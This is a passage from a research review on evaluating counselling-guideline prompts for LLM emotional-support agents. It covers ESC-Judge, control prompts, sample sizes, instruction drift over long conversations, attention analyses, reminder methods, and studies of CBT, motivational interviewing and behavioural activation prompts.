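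A comparison between Llama-3.2-3B with the Hill prompt and GPT-4o-mini without it can't show what the prompt did, because the models differ too. If the Llama agent scores higher, the guideline may have helped it, or Llama may simply suit this rubric better. If it scores lower, the guideline may still have helped, but not enough to make up for a weaker model. The result might still be useful to a developer choosing between a small model with a good prompt and a larger one without.

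The example that Madani and Srihari use to illustrate the guideline has this problem. A help-seeker is struggling to combine a PhD with family life. The instructed agent asks what it is like to feel guilty about the children, while the uninstructed agent gives a numbered list of four suggestions in its third message and another list soon after. The instructed agent is Llama-3.2-3B and the caption identifies the other as GPT-4o, so the difference could come partly from the models rather than the prompt.

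The mixed pairings are of some use for the overall question. Nine of the 15 pairings set an instructed agent against an uninstructed one, and each model appears three times on each side, so an average over all nine balances the models to some extent. That average is less direct evidence than the three same-model pairings, and it doesn't show whether the guideline helped one model and did nothing for another.

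The 375 pairs are also not independent pieces of evidence. If each agent talked with each help-seeker once, the experiment contains 150 conversations, each of which appears in five pairs. One unusually good conversation would then raise its agent's score in all five.

### What would a control prompt add?

Even comparing the same model with and without a prompt doesn't show which part of the prompt made the difference. The Hill prompt adds a counselling role, a method, a tone and 250 words of text all at once. The instruction "Stay conversational" might by itself stop a model from writing numbered lists, and an agent without lists may look more exploratory to a judge.

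Models also change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. As a control, they paraphrased a sentence instead, and the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

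This problem is less serious for ESC-Judge than for the gender test. Yang and colleagues counted any change of answer, in either direction, and random sensitivity produces many such changes. ESC-Judge measures whether the replies moved towards Hill's skills, and random changes would move them away about as often. The greater worry is that any sensible-looking prompt about support would also move them towards those skills.

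Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, shows how to separate these effects. Afrasyab measured how often four models gave confident but unfounded answers to medical questions, many of which lacked important information. The full prompt told the models to list the evidence they had and lacked, judge whether it was enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis if it wasn't. A control prompt kept the same four section labels but left out the instruction to hold back. A third prompt used the labels and told the models to commit to a definite answer.

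| Prompt | Unsafe, overconfident answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Labels without the instruction to hold back | 37.7% |
| Full prompt | 22.9% |
| Labels with an instruction to commit | 79.8% |

The full prompt lowered the rate by 23.8 points. The labels alone accounted for 9.0 points, and the instruction to hold back added 14.8. A comparison with and without the prompt would have attributed all 23.8 points to the instruction. In the last row, the same labels accompanied far worse answers, so the judge model wasn't giving better scores just because the labels were present.

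The control was not entirely neutral, because it still asked the models to report whether they had enough information, and the label "evidence missing" is itself a hint. Some of the 9.0 points may therefore come from the idea behind the prompt and not from its layout. A counselling control that kept the headings "Exploration", "Insight" and "Action" would have the same problem, because a model trained on text about counselling can infer what belongs under them.

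A safer control would match the guideline in length but leave out its method. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used such a control when testing a reminder meant to stop models from inferring false correlations. The control text contained only instructions such as to read carefully and format the answer properly. Both texts changed the models' internal activity related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased activity related to analytical and causal reasoning.

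For Hill's guideline, the placeholder could tell the model to act as a supportive counsellor and be warm, respectful and conversational, then fill the remaining space with instructions about clear language and spelling. It would not mention open questions, stages or holding back advice. If the model does better with the guideline than with this placeholder, Hill's method probably helps. If the two prompts do equally well and both beat the bare model, a developer could get the same benefit by asking for a warm counsellor.

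A test would also benefit from including a short prompt that states only the chatbot's role. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) compared a control prompt with one that added only a persona and one that added both a persona and explicit directives. The prompt with directives added an average of 83.8 tokens and 2.24 headings per reply. A guideline prompt may also change length and layout, so a test should report both, because the judge may be responding to them.

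Paraphrasing the prompt would also test whether the results depend on its wording. ESC-Judge tried only one way of writing down Hill's method. Afrasyab tested two paraphrases of the full medical prompt. On the same questions, they lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original, which suggests that the idea mattered more than the exact phrasing. If paraphrases of the Hill prompt gave very different results, we would have learned something about one particular text but little about the guideline.

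### More runs or more roles?

Each message is partly random, so running each role again would show how much a verdict depends on chance. Afrasyab repeated 40 questions five times with two models. All five runs agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in only 68% of cases, but the average benefit of the prompt was clearly positive in every run. Verdicts on whole conversations may well be less stable than verdicts on single answers, because conversations have more opportunities to diverge.

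Repetition has a limit, though. Running 25 roles four times gives 100 pairs of conversations, but still only 25 help-seekers. The standard error of the average stage score is roughly

√( (role variance + run variance / k) / n )

where n is the number of roles and k is the number of runs for each. Role variance is how much the guideline's benefit really differs from one help-seeker to another, and run variance is how much it changes when the same help-seeker has the conversation again. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.20 between roles and 0.29 between runs. One run of 25 roles gives a standard error of 0.07. Four runs of each bring it down to 0.05, but 100 different roles with one run each would bring it down to 0.035 for the same number of conversations. Since ESC-Judge can generate new cards automatically, more roles would usually be the better purchase, with a few repeats to measure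 the noise.

The analysis should also compare results within each pair. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, and ESC-Judge follows the same principle by using the same role for both agents. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also gives formulas for clustered data, which apply here because repeated conversations with the same role form a cluster. Treating four conversations with the same unhappy marketing specialist as if they came from four people would make the confidence interval too narrow.

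A further check would show what result the procedure gives when there is no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Here, that would mean running the uninstructed agent twice on every role and giving the judge both sets of transcripts. The average should be close to 0.5, and its distance from 0.5 would roughly indicate how large a difference chance alone can produce. Kaplan (2026), whose method the paper adapts, also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the test should detect. An agent told to give advice in its first message would be a good positive control, because any usable judge should rank it below the Hill agent on exploration.

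Showing that a guideline has little or no effect also takes planning. If a guideline scores 0.52 and the interval includes 0.5, we can't conclude that it has no effect, because the test may have been too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is smaller than a limit the researchers have chosen. For example, they might decide in advance that an average between 0.45 and 0.55 is too close to 0.5 to matter. With a standard deviation of 0.35, it would take about 190 roles for the whole interval to fit inside that range, even if the average came out at exactly 0.5.

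### Counting what the agent does

Even with all of these improvements, the comparison would only rank two agents. If the uninstructed agent gives advice in eight of its ten messages and the instructed agent gives it in six, the judge may rightly prefer the instructed agent on exploration, even though both ignore the guideline most of the time. To find out whether an agent follows its instructions, one has to count how many of its messages follow them.

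Raters assess a counsellor's use of motivational interviewing with a standard tool, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) applies version 4.2 to language models and notes that earlier studies often relied on expert ratings instead. A simple measure for Hill's model might count the open questions, reflections of feeling and pieces of advice in each message, and record when the first suggestion appears. It should cover what the guideline discourages as well as what it prescribes, since BOLT showed that a model can ask more questions without giving less advice.

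Raw totals can mislead when conversations differ in length. *DiaCBT* (2025), a project on cognitive behavioural therapy, reports that its model asked an average of 9.04 questions per session, about twice the 4.46 asked by a baseline called "Standard". But its sessions were also longer, averaging 12.05 turns compared with 6.72, so the difference per turn is much smaller, at 0.75 questions against 0.66. The per-turn difference is larger for in-depth questions, which ask people to elaborate on their thoughts and feelings, at 0.61 against 0.41. ESC-Judge's conversations also vary in length, because the classifier can end them early, so a count of Hill's skills would also need to be divided by the number of turns.

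## Do the gains hold from the first stage to the last?

In ESC-Judge, Madani and Srihari found that agents given the Hill prompt beat their uninstructed counterparts in all three stages: exploration, insight and action. The gap was smallest in action. This is fairly good evidence that the prompt changed something, but it doesn't show whether an agent keeps following the guideline as a conversation goes on. Each stage is a group of skills that the judge looks for anywhere in the transcript, so an agent could win exploration by asking three good questions at the start and then give tips until the end.

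### A small model beats a larger one

Madani and Srihari's example of a win in exploration is the conversation with the PhD student who feels guilty about neglecting family. The winning agent, Llama-3.2-3B, has only about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The caption names its uninstructed opponent as GPT-4o, which may be a slip because the only GPT agent in the experiment was GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT models are stronger than Llama-3.2-3B.

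This is less surprising than it sounds, because asking someone what their guilt feels like takes little ability. The GPT model could surely have asked that instead of going straight to suggestions.

The small model also seems to make a mistake that could easily go unnoticed in an exploration score. The help-seeker says they feel guilty about not spending enough time with their grandchildren, and the agent asks about a time when they connected with their children. The open question about feelings follows the prompt, but the agent may have lost track of whom the person is worried about.

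### Why is the gap smallest in action?

Madani and Srihari think the gap is small because language models readily give advice even without a guideline. That fits BOLT's finding that GPT-4 offered solutions far more often than human therapists did.

But the action skills also include settling on a specific change and checking that the person is ready to plan, and a list of four tips does neither. If Madani and Srihari are right, the gap should be smallest for brainstorming and larger for the other two action skills. Their comparison of instructed and uninstructed agents groups the skills by stage, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

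The instructed agents might also reach the action stage too late. The 20-turn limit counts both speakers' messages, so each agent gets ten, and the first is the greeting. If an instructed agent spends four messages on exploration and three on insight, it has two left for action, while the uninstructed agent has been making suggestions since its third message. The instructed agent might handle action better in those two messages and still come out only slightly ahead at that stage.

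The printed example is mild evidence against this. By the seventh turn, the instructed Llama has asked about the guilt, pointed out that the person copes by burying themselves in work, and suggested looking for "a more balanced approach". It has touched on all three stages in four messages, and at that speed an agent would have plenty of time for action. But this is a single conversation, and a small model may move through the stages faster than the others.

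Running the same roles for 40 turns would help distinguish the two explanations. If instructed agents run out of time, their lead in the action stage should grow. If uninstructed agents are already good at that stage, the extra turns should make little difference.

The scoring could also shrink the gap. Inconsistent verdicts count as ties, so scores will be closer to even on any skill where the judge has difficulty comparing the agents, regardless of how well they performed.

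### A stage is not a period of time

In ESC-Judge, an open question can earn as much credit in the last message as in the first, and a sensible plan can earn as much credit far too early as at the right time. The stage scores reflect the range of an agent's skills, but not the order in which it used them or for how long.

The order of steps matters a great deal in some therapies. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the example of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the therapist prepares the client, guides them through the traumatic memory in imagination, and then helps them process it. A model that skipped the second step, which is supposed to produce the benefit, could still score well on empathy and fluency. The paper proposes a benchmark that checks each turn, or run of turns, against the relevant phase of the therapy.

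Hill's model is looser, and Liu and colleagues note that real support conversations can't follow a fixed order. So we can't divide a transcript into thirds and expect exploration in the first, insight in the second and action in the last.

This makes fading adherence hard to recognise. Suppose that, over many conversations, an instructed agent gives advice in 10% of its first five messages and 60% of its last five. It may have stopped following the guideline, or it may have explored properly and moved on to action, as Hill recommends. Comparing it with the uninstructed agent helps a little. If that agent gives advice 60% of the time throughout, the prompt's effect has shrunk from 50 percentage points to zero. But both agents may be right to give advice by the end.

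A better test would have the simulated help-seeker raise a new problem late in the conversation. Suppose our apprentice electrician has just decided to text his father about the failed exam. Then he adds, "Also, my mum's been in hospital since Thursday. I haven't been to see her." An agent still following the guideline should go back to exploring, perhaps by asking what the last few days have been like. If it offers three tips for hospital visits instead, it has probably stopped following the guideline.

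### Strategy-following in older models

Instruction drift is the weakening of a prompt's influence as a conversation grows longer. Madani, Saha and Srihari looked for it in Llama-2 and Llama-3, which are now old models (*Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, 2024).

The researchers took human conversations from ESConv, which average about 30 turns, and cut each one at a random point between the 5th and 23rd turn, just after the help-seeker had spoken. They then told the model to write the supporter's next message using a specified one of 15 strategies, such as clarification, offering hope or collaborative planning. They gave the model a definition and sample phrases for each strategy.

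A classifier then predicted which strategy each reply used, and a reply counted as correct if the prediction matched the instruction. The standard layout puts the strategy in the system prompt, before the conversation. With this layout, accuracy fell as the conversation got longer, and the replies became generic whatever the strategy. The table gives the average accuracy over all conversation lengths.

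| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard layout | 14.4% | 59.4% |
| Best rearranged layout | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Standard layout after fine-tuning | 93.3% | 94.0% |

Random guessing among 15 strategies would give about 7%, so Llama-2 did only about twice as well as chance with the standard layout. Llama-3 did much better but still missed the strategy in four out of ten replies.

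The rearranged layouts added no instructions. The researchers left only the latest one, three or five messages in the chat and moved the rest of the conversation into the system prompt, either before or after the strategy. Both models did best with only the latest message left in the chat. Llama-2 also did slightly better when the strategy came at the end of the system prompt. Rearranging the text raised its accuracy from 14.4% to 76.5%, so Llama-2 was clearly capable of using most of the strategies.

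A developer could copy this layout, but it has a drawback: it gives the help-seeker's own words the authority of a system prompt.

Madani and colleagues used a larger Llama-2 to generate replies with one of the best layouts, then fine-tuned the two smaller models on those replies. They trained the classifier on the same replies, so the fine-tuned models may have learned the phrases that the classifier detects. But the researchers also checked 1,000 of the fine-tuned models' replies by hand and agreed with the classifier 93.6% of the time, so the models do seem to have been using the strategies.

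The fine-tuned Llama-3 didn't always use its assigned strategy well. In one test conversation, a person worried about finding work had just decided to try approaching employers outside their field. The instruction was to plan together. The fine-tuned model replied, "let's work together to come up with a plan that feels comfortable for you", which copies a sample phrase from the strategy's definition almost word for word. The ordinary Llama-3 offered to help with the application and cover letter. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the ordinary model's reply because it was more specific. Across 500 comparisons, though, it preferred the fine-tuned model in 50.8% and the ordinary one in 13.9%; the rest were ties.

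Each model in this experiment wrote only one message, following a history that human supporters had written, often using other strategies. The results show that a long history makes a new instruction harder to follow. This may not apply to an agent that has been exploring for ten messages, because its own earlier replies are examples of what the guideline asks for.

### Strategy Relevant Attention

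Madani and colleagues suspected that the strategy was receiving less of the models' attention as conversations grew longer. Attention here means the weights a language model assigns to earlier tokens as it writes each new one. Many components called attention heads, arranged in layers, assign these weights. For each new token, the weights in each head add up to 1, and a larger weight gives an earlier token more influence on that head's output.

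Strategy Relevant Attention (SRA) is the average weight that the strategy's tokens receive while the model writes its reply:

SRA = Σ A(m, h, r, s) / (M × H × R × S)

M is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each layer, R the number of tokens in the reply and S the number of tokens in the strategy instruction. A(m, h, r, s) is the weight that head h in layer m gives to strategy token s at reply token r. The sum runs over every combination of m, h, r and s.

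For Llama-3, the logarithm of SRA rose from −6.92 with the standard layout to −5.76 with the layout that drew the most attention to the strategy. If these are natural logarithms, the average weight roughly tripled, from 0.0010 to 0.0032.

SRA will almost inevitably decline somewhat as a conversation grows. If an attention head spread its weight evenly, each token would receive 0.002 in a text of 500 tokens and 0.0005 in a text of 2,000. The strategy's weight would fall by three quarters, even though each of its tokens still received as much weight as any other token in the text.

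In a workshop version of the paper with the same title, Madani and Srihari (2025) found this decline with the standard layout in Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so a larger model didn't prevent it. Attention stayed higher and steadier when the chat contained only one message and the strategy was at the end of the system prompt.

Attention and accuracy rose together across the versions of each model, with a correlation of 0.94 for Llama-2 and 0.80 for Llama-3, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But each model had only eight versions, and attention can't explain all the differences between them. The fine-tuned Llama-3 had almost exactly the same SRA as the ordinary Llama-3 with the highest-attention layout, yet its accuracy was 94.0% compared with 81.1%. The fine-tuned Llama-2 was 17 points more accurate than the ordinary Llama-2 with its best layout,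 also without any increase in attention.

The correlation doesn't show that attention caused the improvement either. Rearranging a prompt both moves the instruction and shortens the chat, and each change could affect both attention and accuracy. A stronger test would keep the text the same and change only the attention weights. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, describe such a method, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 after finding significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. It reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt, however long the conversation becomes. If a counselling agent followed its guideline better under this method, with the same prompt and history, we would have much better reason to think attention was the cause.

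### Longer conversations and severe symptoms

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models in complete conversations. Twelve models acted as clinicians for 50 simulated patients, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical competence and the therapeutic relationship. In 20-turn conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 3.83. Scores fell considerably on every criterion when the conversations ran to 40 turns.

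The models' prompt contained no counselling guideline. It gave them the role of "an AI clinician proxy", listed facts about the patient and introduced a therapeutic conversation. The fall in scores therefore reflects the general quality of the counselling, not drift from a guideline. The judge also read each conversation as a whole, and the models had more chances to repeat a phrase or contradict an earlier message in a longer one. Scoring turns 21 to 40 separately would show more clearly whether the later replies were worse.

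Models also scored up to 5% lower with patients who had severe depression or anxiety, which is about 0.2 points on a score of 3.8. The difference is small, but a poor reply could do these patients the most harm. One of the psychologists who reviewed the conversations criticised a model for giving four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy, who could find it too much to choose among them.

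Another reviewer complained that the clinician "creates all of the solutions automatically" without first drawing out the patient's ideas. Models that give plenty of advice can still be bad at planning with the person, so the gap between instructed and uninstructed agents in ESC-Judge's action stage may be small because both are weak at this.

Pombal and colleagues also tried a very short instruction, which was to write fewer than four sentences per message. By default, the models wrote more than ten. With the instruction, the average score across models rose, but the best model's score fell.

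Shorter conversations may not reveal a problem. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, found no reliable difference in overall scores between conversations of up to six turns and those of seven to 11. Only 38 of its 200 conversations were in the longer group, so it could have missed a modest effect. However, one of its accuracy measures fell as conversations went on.

### Do recent models still drift?

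Recent models still follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, although the best ones decline less. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a rule at the start of a conversation, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and then had a simulated user ask for help with 50 everyday tasks in a row. By the last reply, accuracy in following the rule had fallen by 26% on average. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, it fell by no more than 12%.

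Several rules were much harder to follow than one. Average accuracy fell by 38% when the user stated three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Even Gemini's accuracy fell by 25% and 40%, respectively. The test was strict, because a reply counted as correct only if it satisfied every rule in force. But three rules are few for a counselling guideline. The Hill prompt contains 14 instructions about the stages and five about style.

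We shouldn't apply these percentages directly to counselling. Canaverde and colleagues chose rules that models don't follow by default, whereas part of the Hill prompt, such as the instruction to use empathic language, describes behaviour that most models already show. The rules also came from the user, not a system prompt. When a conversation grew too long for a model to process, the researchers kept only a sliding window of it, which may have removed the rule.

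*IHBench* (2026) is closer to counselling in one respect, because its voice agents have to follow a structured workflow. In 24 of 26 model configurations, the agent became less likely to do its task properly as the conversation went on. The average slope was −0.030 per turn on a log-odds scale. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% success rate would fall to about 75% after ten turns. At the average slope for open-weight models, which anyone can download, it would fall to about 70%. Two OpenAI models, GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2, didn't decline.

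Models that drift often return to what they do by default. *CoReflect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for results in a table. The model complied at first but later returned to ordinary paragraphs, although the content was still correct. In their experiment on models playing students with ADHD, Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in that role, which is presumably closer to how a model writes anyway.

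If counselling agents behave in the same way, drift should harm exploration most, since many models give advice by default. The prompt would then lose its effect in the stage where it matters most, and the agent would probably still look competent in the action stage.

Models don't always follow instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, models followed early instructions as well or better in longer dialogues. The researchers had supplied the earlier replies and checked that they followed the instructions, so the models had good examples to imitate. This suggests that an agent's first few messages matter more than their number would imply, because the agent may later repeat what it did in them, whether that was exploring well or giving tips.

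Drift in real conversations is also hard to measure because automated labelling can miss it. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) used a language model to find the turns where a voice assistant for older adults departed from its planned session. In a set of sessions also labelled by people, the model found 15 of the 30 departures that people found, with no false positives. A study that relied on such a labeller would overstate how closely the agent followed its plan, though it could still report the right trend over time if the labeller missed about the same share of departures early and late.

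### Bringing an agent back to its instructions

A model that has drifted may still be able to follow the instruction. When the user in SEQUOR replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level, though it then often fell faster than before. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns as it received conflicting style requests. A reminder of the original rules on the fourth turn immediately brought it back within the limit.

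The simplest remedy is therefore to repeat the instruction. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) automates this by keeping the standing instruction explicit in the input for each reply, so that earlier messages don't bury it. In one example, the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "r". The ordinary system does this on the first turn but not on the fourth or tenth. The modified system also fails on the fourth turn but succeeds on the tenth. One example can't show how often the method works, but the fourth turn shows that a model can fail to follow an instruction even when it is explicit in the input.

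Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item questionnaire, and the researchers tracked how far the scores moved from their starting values.

Repeating the whole description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. Drift fell by 87% when another model compared the latest questionnaire scores with the first ones and wrote a short correction about whatever had changed. None of the methods eliminated drift, and waiting until the scores showed a problem worked no better than sending reminders on a fixed schedule.

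The 87% probably overstates how well the monitor works, because its corrections addressed the same 18 items that the judges later scored. The model was also playing a student, which is a different task from counselling one. Still, it makes sense that a specific correction would work better than repeating everything.

Repeating the full Hill prompt halfway through a conversation could even make the agent greet the person again, since the prompt's first instruction is to greet them warmly. A monitor could instead tell the agent, "She has just mentioned a new worry, and your last two messages were advice. Ask about the worry first." To test whether this helped, researchers would need to score the agent with a different measure from the monitor's.

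Another option, for developers who can modify the model itself, is to steer it while it writes. *DIAL* (2026) steers a model towards a chosen concept at every token, but the effect still weakened over a conversation. Over turns 2 to 10, replies scored 0.65 points lower than replies to the same requests asked separately. Because the steering was always present, growing distance from an earlier instruction can't fully explain this decline. The accumulated conversation itself also seems to influence the replies.

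Steering lasted longer when training included earlier conversation turns. The overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn without that training. But even with the same training, a related version that relied on a line of text in the first message stopped expressing the concept at the second turn and scored 0.12 by the tenth. A counselling prompt also relies on text at the start of the conversation, so developers may need to repeat the guideline as well as train on long conversations.

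## Do other guidelines and other models show the same gain?

ESC-Judge tested one guideline on three small models, and a language model decided which conversations were better. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) later tested a very different guideline in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. They had GPT-4-turbo counsel simulated clients in Japanese with either a one-line prompt or a detailed procedure, and counselling experts clearly preferred the sessions with the procedure.

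### Two reflections before every question

The one-line prompt was "You are a supportive and encouraging counsellor". The longer one, the Structured Multi-step Dialogue Prompt, sets a repeating cycle of three counsellor turns. The counsellor first paraphrases what the client said in one sentence and adds a nuance. After the client responds, the counsellor paraphrases again and adds further meaning. The counsellor may ask a question only after the client's next reply.

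Suppose a client says, "My new manager checks everything I do." The counsellor might reply, "It sounds as though you've lost the trust you used to have." The client says yes. The counsellor adds, "And being checked makes you doubt work you were once sure of." The client says, "I suppose it does." The counsellor can then ask which part troubles the client most.

That is the first of seven questions, which the counsellor must ask in order. The next five cover the ideal outcome, what the client has already tried, what else they are doing, what resources could help and what they could do right away. The last encourages the client to take a first step. The prompt also tells the model to avoid advice as far as possible and to label any advice as an opinion that the client is free to ignore.

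Each session had ten exchanges, which was enough for only three of the seven questions. If the counsellor had followed the prompt exactly, the session would have ended just after it asked what the client had already tried. Kiuchi and colleagues didn't count reflections or questions, so their ratings don't show how closely GPT-4-turbo kept to the rhythm.

Claude 3 Opus played all the clients, who were women and men in their 20s, 40s and 60s with problems at work. Fifteen experts, 11 of whom had at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5. Between eight and ten experts rated each session. The sessions were labelled Moon, Star and Sun, and the experts didn't know what the labels meant.

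Two of the five ratings concern how the counsellor handles what the client says about change. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* that, besides change talk, clients produce sustain talk, which defends the way things are. A client who says "I could ask to move teams, but at least I know this one" is doing both. A good counsellor cultivates change talk by inviting more of it and softens sustain talk by acknowledging it without arguing.

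| Expert rating (1–5) | One-line prompt | Structured prompt | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 2.54 | 3.42 | 0.84 (0.41 to 1.28) |
| Softening sustain talk | 2.87 | 3.20 | 0.24 (−0.26 to 0.73) |
| Partnership | 2.09 | 3.20 | 1.04 (0.60 to 1.48) |
| Empathy | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.93 (0.51 to 1.35) |
| Overall quality | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.80 (0.44 to 1.16) |

(The differences come from a separate analysis that paired each expert's ratings, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the averages.)

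Gains of 0.8 to 1.0 on a five-point scale are large. The result is also stronger than ESC-Judge's in one respect. The comparison prompt already told the model to be a supportive counsellor, so that role alone can't explain the improvement.

The result for sustain talk is unclear because the interval includes zero. The simulated clients seldom resisted, so the counsellor had little sustain talk to soften. The experts also hardly agreed with one another on this rating.

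The comparison of prompts uses many ratings but only 12 sessions, one for each client with each prompt, and a second run might have gone differently. Kiuchi heads the association that funded the work. Some of the raters were co-authors, but like the other raters, they saw only the coded labels.

The structured prompt limited each reflection to one sentence, limited the number of questions, fixed their order and discouraged advice. Any one of these changes could have produced much of the gain. For example, a model that usually writes long replies might seem more like a partner simply because its shorter replies leave the client more room.

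The experts still criticised many things, including shallow reflections of emotion. GPT-4-turbo often restated what the client had just said, which satisfied the wording of the two-reflection rule but not what a counsellor would mean by it. The prompt asked for a new nuance each time but gave little guidance on where to find one. Kiuchi and colleagues suggest naming the things to listen for, such as unspoken feelings, personal values and conflicting motives.

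A third set of sessions used Claude 3 Opus as the counsellor, also with the structured prompt. Claude's overall score was 3.25, almost the same as GPT-4-turbo's 3.22. This doesn't show that the structured prompt improved Claude's counselling, because no Claude sessions used the one-line prompt, and Claude might have scored just as well with it. The GPT-4-turbo sessions with the one-line prompt can't serve as a baseline for Claude, because both the model and the prompt differ.

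### Does a guideline make a model act like a therapist?

A prompt for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) had a large effect on GPT-4, though the headline figure may overstate how good it is at counselling. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls the instructed agent LLM4CBT. Its prompt describes a professional therapist whose job is to draw out automatic thoughts, the quick and often unnoticed thoughts that a situation sets off. For example, someone whose manager frowns in a meeting might think, "She's going to get rid of me."

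The prompt also explains the downward arrow technique, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true. For example, "If she did get rid of you, what would that say about you?" might lead to the answer "That I was never good enough." The prompt includes example questions and tells the model to reflect and normalise instead of offering solutions. The comparison agent was the same version of GPT-4 with no instructions about the therapist role, the technique or the preferred behaviours.

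Both versions replied to clients' messages from 366 real therapy conversations. GPT-4 then labelled each reply with one of BOLT's 13 behaviours, and Kim and colleagues checked whether the label matched what the human therapist had done at that point. The match rate rose from 11.50% without the prompt to 20.75% with it, and from 16.21% to 43.38% when the behaviours were grouped into five broad categories.

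But an agent could beat both of the instructed version's scores without reading the client's message. Of the 7,669 human replies, 3,927 were questions, so an agent that always asked a question would match the therapists' category in 51.2% of cases. If it always asked about the client's experiences, it would also match the specific behaviour in 36.8%.

So the match rate is mostly a sign that the prompt made GPT-4 ask more questions. The uninstructed version rarely asked any and usually offered normalising remarks instead. The match rate is weak evidence that the instructed version asked at the right moments. To save money, Kim and colleagues gave the models only the client's latest message, so they had less context for judging when to ask than the human therapists, who had heard the whole session.

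The prompt was mainly meant to draw out automatic thoughts, but there is less evidence that it did. The two versions each talked for four rounds with simulated patients whose role cards listed their automatic thoughts. Another model then tried to infer these thoughts from the conversation. Kim and colleagues give one example for each of three disorders but no success rate. For a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the model inferred suitable thoughts from both conversations. For patients with generalised anxiety and post-traumatic stress, it inferred more detail from the instructed version's conversations, such as the anxious patient's belief that they weren't competent enough and would lose their job.

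In one example, a simulated patient with post-traumatic stress was unsure about being ready to talk. The instructed agent replied, "Whenever you are ready," while the uninstructed one mentioned that it was an AI and asked another question. Since most of the prompt is about asking questions, it is encouraging that the instructed agent could refrain from asking one, but a single example doesn't show how reliably it does this.

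*AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* compares two prompts for GPT-4, so it has no uninstructed version. A trained classifier rated 38.45% of responses as high quality with the original prompt and 46.84% with a customised one. Human therapists' responses reached 52.69%. (The reported chi-square of 0.292 can't go with the reported p-value of 0.002. The p-value is about right for a difference of this size, so the chi-square is probably a misprint.)

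The bigger problem is that the researchers based the customised prompt on the features that the classifier scored highly. One of these was using few apostrophes, which they interpreted as a sign of professionalism, so the prompt told GPT-4 not to overuse them. In standardised terms, apostrophes fell nearly three times as much as advice given without permission. Part of GPT-4's improvement may have come from writing "do not" instead of "don't".

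### Seven phases of behavioural activation

Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which people plan activities that could lift their mood and notice how the activities affect them. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that takes GPT-4o through a complete session in German. GPT-4o was able to follow the procedure, but the study did not test it without these instructions, so we can't tell how much the prompt helped.

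The prompt is far more detailed than Hill's 250 words in ESC-Judge. It sets out seven phases: introduction, education about depression, finding activities, planning them, solving problems, rewards and closing. Each phase has a goal, a test for when it is complete, and examples of good and bad dialogue. The prompt also includes a full sample session and limits each message to 30 words. The format rules appear at both the beginning and the end to prevent instruction drift. In early trials, giving the chatbot more freedom made it follow the protocol less closely, so the team fixed the order of the phases.

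GPT-4o also played the 48 simulated help-seekers. Ten clinical experts, two of them licensed psychotherapists and the rest advanced trainees, rated the sessions on 14 components of behavioural activation. Scores ran from 0 to 6, with 3 as the threshold for satisfactory delivery by human therapists.

| Component | Average score | Sessions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing mood | 5.42 | 47 of 48 |
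| Planning activities | 4.98 | – |
| Encouraging the person to track activities and mood | 3.02 | – |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 | 27 of 48 |
| Average of all 14 components | 4.03 | – |

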